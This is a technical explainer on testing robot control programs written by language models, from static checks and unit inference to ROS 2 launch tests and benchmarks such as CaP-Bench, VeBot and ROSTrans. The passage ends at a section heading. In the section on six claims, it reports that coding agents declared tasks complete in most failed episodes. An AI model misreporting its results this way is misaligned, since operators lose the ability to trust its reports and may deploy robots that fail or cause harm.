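# Testing robot control code written by language models before it runs on physical robots

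## Robot programs written by language models, and what a test of one can show

Robots move when software sends commands to their motors. People wrote nearly all of that software by hand until 2022, when language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, began writing some of it. A person gives an instruction in ordinary words, and the model writes a program, usually a short one in Python, that drives a wheeled robot or an arm. A *generated program* is robot control code that a language model has written or edited.

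The main alternative to a program written by a language model is a neural network that turns camera images directly into motor commands. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of the field, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) write that a program leaves explicit logic that people can read, change and run again after the robot has stopped, while a network leaves only its learned weights. People can also test the program before it moves a real robot, which is useful because every physical trial takes robot time and a bad one can break something.

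### From the program to the motors

The following program and its robot, a mobile manipulator (an arm on a wheeled base), are invented. The instruction was to fetch a bottle from a table.

```python
def fetch_bottle(robot):
    robot.drive_to("table")
    bottle = robot.detect_object("bottle")
    x, y, z = bottle.position
    robot.open_gripper()
    robot.go_to_pose(x, y, z + 0.15, speed=1.0)
    robot.go_to_pose(x, y, z, speed=1.0)
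    robot.close_gripper()
    robot.go_to_pose(x, y, z + 0.15, speed=1.0)
    robot.drive_to("user")
    robot.open_gripper()
    return "bottle delivered"
```

Every call that begins with `robot.` runs a *primitive*, a ready-made function that the program may use but does not contain. In this invented interface, `detect_object` returns the bottle's position in metres relative to the camera, or an empty result if no bottle is in view. `go_to_pose` moves the hand to a point measured from the robot's base, at a speed in metres per second. `close_gripper` returns true if the fingers closed on something, but the program ignores the result. The code is easy to read but has several faults.

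To carry out `go_to_pose`, a planner works out which joint angles would put the hand at the requested pose (inverse kinematics), then looks for a path that avoids the table. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes the source code of such functions for the Franka, a common research arm. One function takes a position and an orientation and returns seven joint angles, one per joint. A second moves the arm to those angles and waits until it gets there. The `close_gripper` function commands the fingers to shut, lets the simulator run for 30 steps and returns nothing, so a program that calls it gets no indication of whether the hand holds an object.

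The commands then travel through ROS 2, the most widely used open-source software framework for robots. A ROS 2 system consists of separate running programs, called *nodes*, such as one for the camera, one for the arm and one for navigation. Nodes communicate in three ways. A *topic* is a stream of messages, such as camera images, that any number of nodes can receive. A *service* is a request with a reply, suited to quick tasks such as checking the current state of a sensor. An *action* is a long-running job with progress reports, such as driving to the table. The robot's own controller works at the lowest level, comparing the measured joint positions with the commanded ones many times a second and adjusting the motors.

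The program specifies where to grasp, in what order to move and when to stop, and other software computes how to move the joints. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same division. A test that runs the program also runs everything under it, so a missed grasp looks much the same whether the program or the planner caused it.

### From Code as Policies to coding agents

In the first systems of 2022, the language model chose skills one at a time from a fixed menu ("pick up pot", then "place on stove") and wrote no code. Code as Policies, which Jacky Liang and colleagues released later that year, had the model write Python instead. Its programs queried perception functions, did geometry with standard numerical libraries and called control primitives, and they could contain their own feedback loops. On long tasks with unfamiliar objects and instructions, the programs succeeded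 80% of the time, against 64% for a planner that worked in plain language, according to Li and colleagues. Code as Policies also notes that a program can do only what the available primitives allow.

Fu and colleagues built their benchmark, CaP-Bench, to measure how much of the success is due to the model and how much to the people who wrote the primitives. Twelve language models wrote programs for simulated tasks such as lifting a cube, wiping up a spill and passing an object from one arm to another, with 100 trials per task. The researchers then withdrew the help of the primitives in steps.

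At the level that gave models the most help, they could call a function like `sample_grasp_pose("red cube")`, which read the cube's exact position from the simulator. At the next level, the same functions had to work from camera images, which introduced errors. The third level replaced these ready-made functions with the parts people had built them from: one function to outline an object in an image, another to propose grasps from a depth image, and another for inverse kinematics. The last level also removed the usage examples from the documentation.

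Average success fell at every step. Fu and colleagues attribute only part of the fall to code that no longer ran. The project's web page, *LMs Can Zero-Shot on Robotics Tasks*, reports that the share of programs that ran at all collapsed among weaker models. Other programs ran to the end but failed the task. No model writing its program in one go matched the human reference. Seven of the researchers set that reference by writing scripts with the same functions and debugging them until they averaged 88.5%. The web page reports a success rate of a little over 30% for the best models.

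Those scores were out of date within the year. By then, general-purpose coding agents, which write code, run it, read the result and edit again, were being used on robots as well as software repositories. In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) gave one such agent, Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 5, a terminal on the robot's computer, the ROS 2 documentation and a few starter scripts. Without any of the ready-made grasping functions, the agent succeeded in 99.0% of trials on CaP-Bench. The human scripts average 82.6% on the same seven tasks (the 88.5% matches their average without cube re-stacking, on which they succeeded only 47% of the time).

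The comparison with the earlier models is loose, though. They wrote one program and could not revise it, whereas the agent could take new images after a missed grasp and try again, with the simulator paused while it reasoned. Its 99.0% score measures the agent and its code together, and is little evidence of how well the last script it wrote would work alone.

The dependence on outside help remains. When Lyu and colleagues withheld depth cameras and grasp-finding modules, their nine combinations of model and agent software succeeded in 2.7% to 73.3% of attempts. The test closest to fetching a bottle involved multi-step chores for a mobile manipulator in simulated kitchens. Chu and colleagues' set-up had a 28.1% success rate there on the chores classed as unseen.

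### Six claims, in order

"It works" can mean at least six things about a generated program:

1. The code builds. Every file parses, and the packages it needs are present and compile.
2. It runs, which is to say it starts and reaches its end without crashing. Together with the first claim this is *executability*.
3. It talks to the robot correctly, using the names, message types, units, coordinate frames and timing that the rest of the system expects (*interface conformance*).
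4. It does the task in simulation. This is *functional correctness*, so far only in a simulated world.
5. It does the task on hardware.
6. It does so without harm to people, the robot or its surroundings.

The first claim holds for the bottle program, which is valid Python. But if no bottle is in view, `detect_object` returns an empty result and the fourth line crashes. Valid code in real systems can also crash when it runs. *ROBUST* (Timperley, van der Hoorn and colleagues, 2024) collects 221 bugs from seven software projects built on ROS. In one of them, a package for the TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, did not list a library that it needed at run time, so the image-processing node crashed and no pictures came from the camera.

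If a bottle is in view, the program runs to its last line, but the arm goes to the wrong place because the position is measured from the camera and `go_to_pose` expects one measured from the base. Both positions are just three numbers, so the mismatch raises no error. By the usual camera convention, the third number is the distance out from the lens, so adding 0.15 moves the target away from the camera instead of raising it as intended. This mistake is easy to make. The low-level grasp planner in CaP-X, for example, also returns its grasps in the camera's frame and leaves the conversion to the caller.

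ROS nodes can run but fail to communicate for many other reasons. Nodes find each other's topics by name, and the names are ordinary text, so a misspelt one usually goes unnoticed until the system is running. If a node reads a setting under the wrong name, ROS may supply a default value without warning. In one bug described by Timperley and colleagues, a node sent joint positions without a timestamp, and the receiving nodes discarded them as stale. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) identified 364 faults in how the parts of ROS robots work with each other, their devices and their surroundings. These faults affected stages of the robots' work from receiving a task to carrying it out.

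Even if someone corrects the coordinates, so that every call is correct, the fingers can still close beside the bottle. The robot then drives off with an empty hand, and its program returns "bottle delivered". In an example from CaP-X, a small model had to stack a red cube on a green one. Its program computed the right spot above the green cube, moved the hand there and opened the gripper, but it had never picked up the red cube. Lyu and colleagues also found failed tasks in which the robot had completed the motions it was commanded to make. For the same reason, *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) logs the commands sent and the outcomes observed separately.

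The program's closing message is no evidence either, and a coding agent's own verdict is not much better. In *RUIBench* (2026), 82.1% of the failed episodes (runs from a starting state to an end) with Claude Code ended with a claim that the task was complete, as did 70.9% of those with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

*RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) gives one rough measure of the gap between code that runs and code that makes a robot behave properly. Three leading models tried to repair 33 defects in a ROS 2 navigation system. They succeeded 66.7% of the time on defects where the process only had to keep running, and 22.2% of the time on those where the simulated robot had to behave properly. The first group has only six defects, and crashes may be easier to fix, so the difference in grading may not explain all of the gap.

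A program that succeeds in simulation can fail on a real robot, a problem roboticists call the sim-to-real gap. Li and colleagues report an experiment in which a program for plugging in a charger, developed in simulation, never succeeded on real robot arms.

A program can also do harm while completing its task. Suppose the bottle program, now with a working grasp, brings the bottle to its user. On the way, it drives the base through the room with the arm still stretched out in front, and it moves the hand at a metre per second whether or not someone is reaching for a glass. A test that checks only where the bottle ended up would count this as a success. Some researchers therefore count damage separately. Li and colleagues cite a comparison on a real arm in which Code as Policies took 53 irreversible actions, while a method that checked its programs against the task and the observed scene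 before acting took 7.

Establishing a higher claim does not fully establish the lower ones, either. If a robot fetches the bottle once, the lines it executed worked under that day's conditions, but the code still crashes when the bottle is missing.

### Why robot code seldom comes with tests

In ordinary software, a repository usually has a test suite, and a coding agent can get much of this evidence by running it after every edit. Robot code mostly lacks such a suite. The ROBUST collection includes 156 fixed bugs that caused failures at start-up or while the system was running. Developers added or changed a test along with the fix for only 15 of them, though the projects may well have had other tests.

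The collection is also old. Tuzikov points out that it covers systems from 2010 to 2018 that used ROS 1, the predecessor of ROS 2, and he knows of no similar count for ROS 2. His own experience fits the pattern, because the one existing test he could borrow for his benchmark did not distinguish the faulty code from the repaired code.

*Robo-SWE* (2026) is the best evidence that developer-written tests for robot software do exist in some quantity. It gathers reported issues from 28 robot software repositories, along with the developers' own tests. However, five of the repositories supply 56% of the tasks, and *Robo-SWE* cautions that passing the tests does not guarantee how a robot will behave.

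Testing is difficult partly because a physical test needs a robot or a simulator, someone or something has to put the bottle back on the table each time, and two runs of the same program can end differently. Somebody must also first write down a *pass criterion*, the rule that decides whether a run counts as a success. It may concern only the final state or, in temporal-logic tests, the order of events along the way. The instruction "Fetch the bottle" doesn't include such a rule. Just before reporting success, the invented program opens the gripper in mid-air next to the user, and the instruction does not settle whether a bottle on the floor at the user's feet has been fetched.

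## Checks on the code before it runs

*Static analysis* software can find some faults in a generated program by examining the code without running it, so it needs no robot, simulator or person to reset the scene between trials. It usually takes seconds. The checks differ mainly in how much information about the robot someone has to supply first.

### Parsing and compiling

A parser needs only the source text and the grammar of the programming language. It reports where the text breaks the grammar, such as a missing bracket. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) tested Python code from six language models, most of them now old. Syntax error rates among the stronger models ranged from almost nothing to 15.6%, and the largest group of errors came from explanations mixed in with the code.

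Compiling checks more in some languages than in others. A C++ compiler checks that every called function exists and gets the right types of argument. Python only translates the file into an internal form, without looking up any names, so a call to `robot.grip_close()` compiles even if the robot has no such function and fails only when that line runs.

Code that compiles can still have many faults. *RoboDx* (Dan, 2026) injects faults into the Python navigation software of a simulated wheeled robot, using 143 kinds of small edit that leave the code able to compile. One edit makes the watchdog, the routine that stops the motors when commands stop arriving, compare a time in microseconds with a threshold on the wrong scale. Another makes the controller send its turning speed under a field name that the motors do not read.

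Language models make mistakes of this sort on their own. Chen, Su and Cummings (2025), in *Assessing LLM code generation quality through path planning tasks*, had six models write route planners for a 20 × 20 grid and repaired any syntax errors by hand. Some of the planners left the grid. Some built search trees in which two points were each other's parent, which sent the program into an endless loop, and one counted a diagonal step as the same length as a straight one. When asked for a Voronoi planner, which keeps as far from obstacles as it can, none of the six models produced one, and five wrote a different algorithm instead. Current models would probably do better, but a compiler would not catch any of these faults.

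### Names and types

A type checker such as Mypy or Pyright catches some errors that Python's compiler misses, such as calls to functions that do not exist, missing arguments and values of the wrong type. Besides the program, it needs *type stubs*, files that list a library's functions with the kinds of value they take and return. Stubs for popular libraries are easy to get, but a robot's primitives may exist in only one laboratory, in which case someone there has to write or generate the stubs.

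The bottle program would pass as written, because it does not declare what `robot` is and the checker has nothing to compare the calls with. If somebody adds the declaration and a stub, the checker can confirm that all nine calls exist. The stub's return type for `detect_object` allows an empty result, so the checker also warns that `bottle.position` on the fourth line may fail. This identifies the missing-bottle crash before the program runs.

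The mix-up between camera and base coordinates still goes undetected. Giving the two frames different types in the stub would not help here, because the program immediately unpacks the position into plain `x`, `y` and `z` values, which do not record the frame.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues found that models writing ordinary data-processing code used nonexistent library features in 8.1% to 40% of answers. Static tools caught between 14% and 85% of these nonexistent features, depending on the model and the problem set. After manually reviewing the errors, the researchers estimated that any static method could catch at most 48.5% to 77%.

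The tools also reject good code. Pyright was tested on programs that Claude 3 wrote for BigCodeBench, a set of problems using 139 libraries. Only 32% of the programs it flagged failed, and it flagged only 20% of the failures. A pipeline that sends every warning back to the model would therefore often have it repair programs that already ran. These rates may differ for robot code, because its interfaces are smaller but less familiar.

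### Ranges and units

A range check needs limits for each argument. It compares a number written into the program, such as `speed=1.0`, directly with the limit. For a computed value, it can use *interval analysis*, which carries the lowest and highest possible values through the arithmetic. If a bottle's vertical position `z` is between 0.70 and 0.90 metres, then `z + 0.15` is between 0.85 and 1.05 metres, and the checker compares that interval with the arm's reach.

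Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, applied such checks to 174 model-written Python controllers for a simulated steel-rolling mill. Their audit first ran 29 checks on the structure of the code, such as its function signature, imports, divisions and return paths, and then used interval analysis, solver proofs of safety rules and random tests. The audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per controller and ended with no errors for any controller.

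Even so, the best controller stalled on 5 of 42 unfamiliar jobs. In one, a difference of 0.000015 millimetres stopped it from making the final pass, and it kept requesting a pass too small for the mill to carry out. Every value was within its limits, and no rule required the steel to get thinner. The audit also wrongly flagged 22 controllers for breaking safety rules or output limits, because its list of permitted actions differed from the simulator's until the researchers corrected it.

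Units are harder to check than ranges because the code rarely states them. The ROS convention, Open Robotics' *Standard Units of Measure and Coordinate Conventions*, specifies metres for lengths and radians for angles, but the code stores both as plain floating-point numbers. *Phys* (Kate, Ore and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that infers the units in C++ code for ROS. It collects hints from ROS message fields with known units, variable names, arithmetic and common conversions, and gives each hint a probability.

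In this invented fragment, `turn_by` expects radians:

```cpp
double heading_rad = heading * M_PI / 180;
double dx = step * cos(heading_rad);
turn_by(heading_rad);
turn_by(heading);
```

The last line is wrong. If `heading` is 90, the robot receives a command to turn 90 radians, a little over 14 full turns.

Multiplying by π/180 converts degrees to radians, so Phys treats the first line as a hint that `heading` is in degrees, with confidence 0.9. A second rule, with confidence 0.95, links the hint to the variable. The hint and the statement that `heading` is in degrees can each be true or false, and Phys multiplies the weights for each combination. The combinations in which `heading` is in degrees add up to 0.95 and all combinations add up to 1.09, so the probability that it is in degrees is 0.95 / 1.09, or about 0.87. By the same reasoning, `heading_rad` is probably in radians, and its use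 inside a cosine makes that more likely.

The two calls to `turn_by` therefore pass different units to the same argument. This is one of the four kinds of conflict that Phys checks for, along with adding, comparing and assigning mismatched units. Because the two variables share an argument, the full calculation also uses evidence about each one to infer the units of the other. By default, Phys reports a conflict only if it occurs in all three of the most likely unit assignments, so it might not report this one.

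A check cannot infer the unit of the bare number in a lone call such as `turn_by(90)`. If the function expects radians, limiting the range to one full turn would reject 90 but accept a 5 that was meant as degrees.

Kate and colleagues checked by hand 190 reports from 60 files that Phys had flagged, and judged 156 (82.1%) correct. Most false alarms came from variables that programmers had deliberately used for two quantities, such as forward speed and turning speed. Nobody knows how many conflicts the tool missed. It treats centimetres and metres as the same unit because both are lengths, and would miss Dan's microsecond fault for the same reason. It would also miss the fault in the bottle program's coordinates, which are in metres in both frames.

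### A navigation call that comes too early

The bottle program begins with `robot.drive_to("table")`, which requires knowing the robot's position. Many robots use SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), which builds a map from sensor readings while working out the robot's position on it. Suppose the invented robot starts SLAM only when a program calls `robot.start_localisation()`, which the bottle program never does.

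All the checks described so far would miss this fault. The line parses and compiles, `drive_to` exists and takes text, and the line contains no number whose range or unit could be wrong. To catch the fault, a checker also needs the rule that `drive_to` requires an earlier call to `start_localisation`. It can then go through the calls in order and report the missing one.

Adding the call may not be enough. If `start_localisation` returns before SLAM has finished starting, the next line runs too early even though the calls are in the right order.

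*An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same example. The instruction was to get the TV remote from the table, and the generated program started navigating before SLAM was ready. It also gave a negative distance to a command for driving backwards, and later sent the robot to a point that could have become unreachable if furniture had been moved. The paper's system, VeBot, has a check for each of these problems.

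### VeBot's language and its checks

With VeBot, the model writes in a small language called Robot Control Language (RCL) instead of Python. RCL commands such as `goto 1,4,90;` and `grasp "cup";` each stand for a primitive. RCL also has variables, arithmetic, conditions and loops in the style of Python. The prompt contains the task, the grammar and a short description of the surroundings.

VeBot first checks the program in three passes:

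- The lexical pass splits the text into words, numbers and symbols. It rejects `123.23.45`, which is not a number, and names that begin with a digit.
- The syntactic pass arranges these pieces into a tree according to the grammar. `goto 1,4;` fails here because `goto` also needs a heading.
- The semantic pass walks through the tree in program order. It checks that variables have values before their first use, that arguments have the right type and range, and that required commands come first. A `goto` with no earlier `slam` fails here.

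Each error message gives the line, the faulty fragment and the cause. The analyser skips the fragment and continues, so it can report several errors in one round for the model to correct.

VeBot then turns the program into a *control flow graph*, in which each box holds commands that run in sequence and arrows show branches and loops. It follows the graph from the start and checks each command against the current map, a grid whose cells can be free, occupied or not yet observed. Driving forward requires enough free space, `goto` requires a reachable target, and `grasp` requires an object within the arm's reach.

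If a command passes, VeBot adds it to the verified segment, updates the robot's expected state and checks the next one. If the command would cause a collision or cannot work, VeBot stops checking and sends the model an error message. If the target lies in an area the robot has not observed, VeBot replaces the command with a drive to the nearest reachable point on the known map. The robot then runs the verified segment, which extends the map, and checking resumes. The robot also runs the verified segment before checking continues past a condition such as `if "remote" in item`, whose outcome depends on what the camera finds.

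In the TV remote example, checking pauses at the first `goto` because the robot has not yet observed the target. The robot runs `slam`, drives as near to the target as it can and updates the map. This also deals with the slow start-up, provided that `slam` finishes only once the robot has a position.

VeBot therefore checks each segment against the map before running it, rather than checking the whole program at the start. The robot may already be holding the remote when VeBot finds the way back blocked, and the model then has to rewrite the rest of the program from that point. A segment can also become unsafe after its check, for example if someone moves a chair into the path. Nie and colleagues list re-checking after unexpected changes as future work.

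### Results, and the cost of a smaller language

Nie and colleagues compared VeBot with three methods that write Python: Code as Policies with a single attempt, Code as Policies with Python's error messages fed back to the model, and ProgPrompt. ProgPrompt also feeds back errors, and has the model write its own checks into the program. All the methods with feedback allowed up to five repairs.

On 35 simulated household tasks, VeBot succeeded more than 88% of the time with each of five language models. The best result for any other method was 57.14%, for ProgPrompt with GPT-4o. The researchers then ran 15 tasks on a small wheeled robot with an arm, in a single room:

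| Model | Code as Policies | Code as Policies with error messages | ProgPrompt | VeBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-8B | 20.00% | 33.33% | 33.33% | 80.00% |
| Qwen-14B | 26.67% | 46.67% | 46.67% | 86.67% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 33.33% | 40.00% | 46.67% | 86.67% |
| Qwen-32B | 33.33% | 40.00% | 53.33% | 86.67% |
| GPT-4o | 40.00% | 46.67% | 53.33% | 93.33% |

With VeBot, each model succeeded 12 to 14 times out of 15, and these differences are too small to rank the models. VeBot's lead over the other methods is much larger than the differences between models. That lead could come from the simpler language, the clearer error messages or the map check, but the comparison does not separate their effects.

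"Success" here means that the program ran without program errors or runtime failures, which is closer to executability than to functional correctness. *An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested the group's earlier system on 25 tasks and scored the two separately. The "correctness" in its title refers to passing the compiler's checks. With GPT-4o, 24 programs passed the compiler and 21 did what the task asked, even though the scoring ignored where the robot ended up.

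That earlier language had no conditions or loops and allowed only positive numbers. The model had to write out eight commands for one test task, which was to drive forward and turn right four times, and it had no way to express "If there is no bottle, tell me."

RCL removes much of that restriction, but its commands have few adjustable settings. In the published list, `grasp` takes only the name of an object, so a program cannot specify a grip around the bottle's neck. The listed motion commands have no speed setting, so a program cannot use the bottle program's `speed=1.0` or approach more slowly near a person. Each new ability needs a keyword, a grammar rule and conditions for the map check.

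A program in a small language can still use the wrong units. The earlier system's test tasks gave angles in radians, while RCL's turning commands take degrees. The command `turnleft 1.57;` is valid RCL, but it turns the robot 1.57 degrees instead of a quarter turn.

### A sandbox with a fallback

Kumar (2026), in *Act-Observe-Rewrite*, leaves the language unrestricted and checks much less. After each simulated episode, Claude Code studies images and logs of what happened and rewrites the arm's entire Python controller. The new code first goes into a sandbox, here an isolated namespace, which keeps its names apart from those of the surrounding program. (A namespace alone would not stop code from deleting files.)

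The code must pass three tests. It must compile. It must define a class with two required functions, one that resets the controller and another, `get_action`, that returns the next movement. And the system must be able to create an object of that class without an error. If the code fails any of these tests, the system keeps the last working controller, so a bad rewrite uses up one attempt but the robot still has a controller.

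Creating the object does not run `get_action`, so a misspelt call inside it can go undetected until the arm moves. During the run, the system clamps every movement command to fixed limits, and if the controller crashes at some step, the arm gets a command of zero for that step.

In this scheme, a controller counts as "working" if it loads, even though it may never have done the task. Kumar's hardest task was to stack one cube on another with a tolerance of about 2 centimetres. The first versions used the wrong sign when converting image positions into positions in space, and a camera matrix that followed a different convention. Together, these errors put the cubes' estimated positions off by 5 to 8 centimetres. Versions 0 to 6 all ran, but none stacked the cubes. The agent traced the errors only after observing several versions miss. Correcting them and calibrating the camera raised the success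 rate to 70%, and later versions reached 91%.

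## Running the program against the robot's software interfaces

Reading a program's code isn't enough to fully determine whether the nodes around it will get its messages and be able to use them. A *launch test* checks this by starting the program as a ROS 2 node, sending it the messages it would get from the rest of the robot, and comparing its output with the expected output. The test needs no robot because small stand-in nodes replace the camera, the arm and the wheels.

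### A launch test, step by step

To test the bottle program this way, somebody first has to turn it into a node. Suppose the node starts work when it receives a request on a service, `/fetch_bottle`. It reads the bottle's position from a topic, `/detections`, and sends targets to the arm and the base as actions. The test then goes like this:

1. A script builds the package in a *container*, an isolated software environment with fixed versions of ROS 2 and its libraries. If the build fails, the test ends here.
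2. The test starts the node and the stand-ins, and waits until they are ready.
3. It publishes an invented bottle position on `/detections`.
4. It calls `/fetch_bottle`. The stand-in arm and base record every target they receive and immediately report that they have reached it.
5. It compares the recorded targets and the service's reply with the expected values. Each comparison is an *assertion*, and one false assertion fails the test.
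6. Every wait has a time limit, so a node that never replies fails the test instead of blocking it.
7. The test shuts the nodes down and checks that each process exited normally.

ROS 2's *Writing Basic Integration Tests with launch_testing* builds a test like this for a simulated turtle that moves around a window. The test waits half a second after launch, subscribes to the turtle's position topic for ten seconds and fails unless more than 100 messages arrive. It only counts the messages, so a turtle that reported the wrong position would pass. An example in ROS Index's *ros2 easy test* checks the content of a message. It sends a node a colour with a red value of 0.5 and asserts that the response has the same red value. Checking content catches more faults, but somebody has to work out the right answer in advance.

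A test can also intercept and change the data sent between two nodes. An example in ROS 2's *launch_testing_ros* does this by redirecting topics. With the bottle program, such a test could replace the position with an empty detection and trigger the crash on the fourth line.

The waiting times are a weak point because half a second may be enough for a node to start on an idle computer but not on a busy one. When *Robo-SWE* graded 14 tasks at once on a machine with 12 processor cores, the developers' own fixes failed on 15 ROS 2 tasks. Eleven of those fixes passed on a quiet machine, so those eleven failures were *false rejects*, cases where the test fails a correct program. *Robo-SWE* now grades at most three ROS 2 tasks at a time on a 12-core machine.

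### What has to match

Two nodes can each be correct on their own and still not work together. At least seven things have to agree:

| What has to match | Example of a mismatch | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Names | The detector publishes on `/detection` and the program listens to `/detections` | No positions arrive, and both nodes keep running |
| Message types | A laser scanner's node publishes text | Nodes that expect scans get none |
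| Delivery settings | The program demands a guarantee of delivery that the camera does not offer | The two nodes never connect |
| Coordinate frames | The program sends a camera position as if it were a base position | The arm moves to the wrong place |
| Parameters | The launch file sets `max_speed` and the program reads `speed_limit` | The program uses its default speed |
| Start-up states | Nobody activates a node that starts out inactive | The node runs but publishes nothing |
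| Timing | A message takes longer to arrive than its permitted age | ROS 2 silently drops it |

None of these has to crash anything.

Delivery settings are the least obvious item for someone who learned on older robots. In ROS 1, a publisher and a subscriber connected whenever they used the same topic and message type. In ROS 2, each also has a *Quality of Service* (QoS) profile, and ROS 2's *Quality of Service settings* says they connect only if the subscriber's requirements are no stricter than the publisher's settings. A "reliable" publisher guarantees delivery and may resend messages, while a "best effort" publisher may lose some. A best-effort subscriber can receive messages from a reliable publisher, but a reliable subscriber receives none from a best-effort publisher.

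Subscribers request reliable delivery by default, but the ready-made profile for sensor data uses best effort. If a camera publishes with that profile, a generated node that keeps the default can subscribe to the right topic with the right message type and never receive an image.

A similar rule applies to messages sent before a subscriber joined. If the subscriber requests them but the publisher does not keep them, the two do not connect, and the subscriber misses new messages too. Universal Robots arms do not keep old messages by default, so a program that requests them would receive no messages from the arm.

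Developers can register a function that runs when a node discovers another node with incompatible delivery settings. Without one, they may get little warning of the mismatch. *Dependency Chain Analysis of ROS 2 DDS QoS Policies* (2025) reports that most versions of the messaging software under ROS 2 issue only limited warnings, and that many conflicts appear later as errors or poor performance. The paper presents a tool that checks configuration files against 41 rules about these settings before launch. In *ROS 2 engineering skills for coding agents*, Hong calls generating ROS 2 code "quite different" from working out whether its delivery settings and start-up transitions are right. Hong's project gives coding agents reference documents and validation tools for checking those settings and transitions.

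Another approach is to write down the intended connections and compare the running system with them. *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* (2026) does this with a formal model of the robot's software. When a laser scanner's node published text on `/scan`, the check reported an error with the expected and actual types. It also warned when the node's delivery settings were stronger than the model specified. ROS 2 would still have connected subscribers with the specified settings to that node, so a launch test that only waited for scans would have passed.

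### The bottle in the wrong frame

The bottle program can have the right names, types and delivery settings but the wrong coordinates. Suppose the camera is 1.10 metres above the origin of the base frame and 0.10 metres in front of it, looking straight ahead. It detects the bottle 0.05 metres to the right of the lens, 0.35 metres below it and 0.80 metres in front of it, so the bottle's position in the camera's frame is (0.05, 0.35, 0.80).

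The base frame's axes point forward, left and up, as is usual in ROS. In that frame the same bottle is at (0.90, −0.05, 0.75), so the first arm target, 0.15 metres above it, should be (0.90, −0.05, 0.90). The program instead adds 0.15 to the last camera coordinate and sends (0.05, 0.35, 0.95). In the base frame, that point is beside the robot, about 94 centimetres from where the hand should go, and the arm may well be able to reach it.

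This invented test uses helper functions for the steps above:

```python
def test_first_arm_target(self):
    self.publish_bottle(x=0.05, y=0.35, z=0.80, frame="camera")
    reply = self.call("/fetch_bottle", timeout=10)
    target = self.arm.targets[0]
    assert reply.message == "bottle delivered"
    assert target.frame == "base"
    assert abs(target.x - 0.90) < 0.01
    assert abs(target.y + 0.05) < 0.01
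    assert abs(target.z - 0.90) < 0.01
```

The faulty program passes the first two assertions because it returns "bottle delivered" whatever happens and because `go_to_pose` attaches the label "base" to any three numbers it gets. The test fails only at the third assertion, where `target.x` is 0.05 instead of 0.90.

A checker that compares frame names would therefore miss this fault. *ECM Contracts* (2026) describes such a checker for ROS 2 interfaces and leaves reasoning about the frames themselves to future work. The launch test catches the fault because someone worked out the correct numbers separately from the program.

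A test could easily miss an error in converting camera coordinates to base coordinates. If the test places the camera at the origin of the robot's base, with its axes pointing the same way to simplify the arithmetic, the two sets of coordinates are identical. The faulty program and the corrected one then send the same target, and both pass.

### ROSTrans

*ROSTrans* (Zhao, Shao et al., 2026) used launch tests to grade code that six language models had moved from ROS 1 to ROS 2. Each of the 108 tasks gave the model a ROS 1 program with some of the code removed (13 lines in the median task) and comments describing what the missing parts had to do. The model had to return complete ROS 2 files. The programs came mostly from 70 public repositories and included navigation, arm control, sensor drivers and tutorial examples.

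Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was not among the six models, helped write a reference translation and a set of tests for each task. When a package failed to build or to pass its tests, the model got the logs and tried again. The researchers then checked a sample of translations by hand against the original code, since a model that misread the original could have made the same mistake in both the translation and its tests. The finished benchmark has 976 test functions, with a median of six per task. About 79% of the tasks start the node as a separate process, and 44% subscribe to topics it publishes.

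The models could not change these tests, because the grading system copied the whole reference package and replaced only the files that the task asked for. An answer passed only if the package built and every test ran and succeeded.

To check whether the tests were too easy, Zhao and colleagues then reran each task with a *stub*, a version of the code models had to supply that does nothing. The stub failed on 94 of the 108 tasks. It passed the other 14, so the researchers strengthened those tests until it failed them too. The reference translations passed all 108 when submitted as answers.

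A further check replaced the target files with non-functional content, and 103 tasks failed. The other five evidently passed, which is hard to reconcile with the stub result unless the tests did not need some of the replaced files.

A test doesn't need to be thorough to catch a stub. Even the bottle test with the camera at the base's origin would catch one, because a program that does nothing sends no target.

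### Why so few answers passed

The six models made five attempts at each task. The 3,237 completed attempts ended as follows:

| Outcome | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every test | 254 | 7.8% |
| Built, then failed when run | 1,828 | 56.5% |
| Failed to build | 844 | 26.1% |
| Files missing or unusable | 273 | 8.4% |
| Timeout or fault in the test system | 38 | 1.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest single-attempt success rate, at 10.9%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 10.0%. With 108 tasks, the uncertainty range for the leading score is 5.6% to 16.9%, so the scores are weak evidence of which of the two is better. For 85 of the tasks, no model succeeded in any attempt.

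Most build failures (627 of 844) came from a missing header or message package. Models usually kept a package that the ROS 1 program had used, when they should have dropped or replaced it. They rarely invented functions.

Of the answers that built and then failed, 1,034 failed an assertion, meaning the node ran but did not do what the test expected. Another 483 stopped because Python could not find a module, and 167 had other import errors or syntax errors. The 56.5% figure overstates how much compiling misses because it includes Python faults of kinds that a C++ compiler would catch. The assertion failures alone are 32% of all attempts.

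C++ tasks passed in 10.2% of attempts and failed to build in 46%. Python tasks passed in 5.5% and failed at run time in 93%.

Zhao and colleagues probably go too far in writing that no static check can detect the assertion failures, since a tool with a list of the expected topics and types could find some of the mismatches in the code. But such a tool would have been unlikely to catch the error in one program they examine in detail. The original program requested a list of albums from a music server, then requested the titles on each album in turn. The model's version used the ROS 2 service functions correctly but sent only one request, without specifying what it was requesting. The test caught this by checking the sequence of requests and the printed result.

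That program belonged to the worst category, service clients, in which none of the 300 attempts passed. One of the researchers solved two of these tasks by hand, without seeing the reference, to check that they were possible. Both solutions passed on the first submission.

Results were also poor for the parts of ROS 2 that the bottle program relies on. Tests that used an action passed in 1 of 270 attempts, and those that checked coordinate transforms passed in 2.9%. Tests of start-up transitions never passed. Each of these groups has fewer than ten tasks, so the exact rates could easily differ with other programs.

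### The objection about build files

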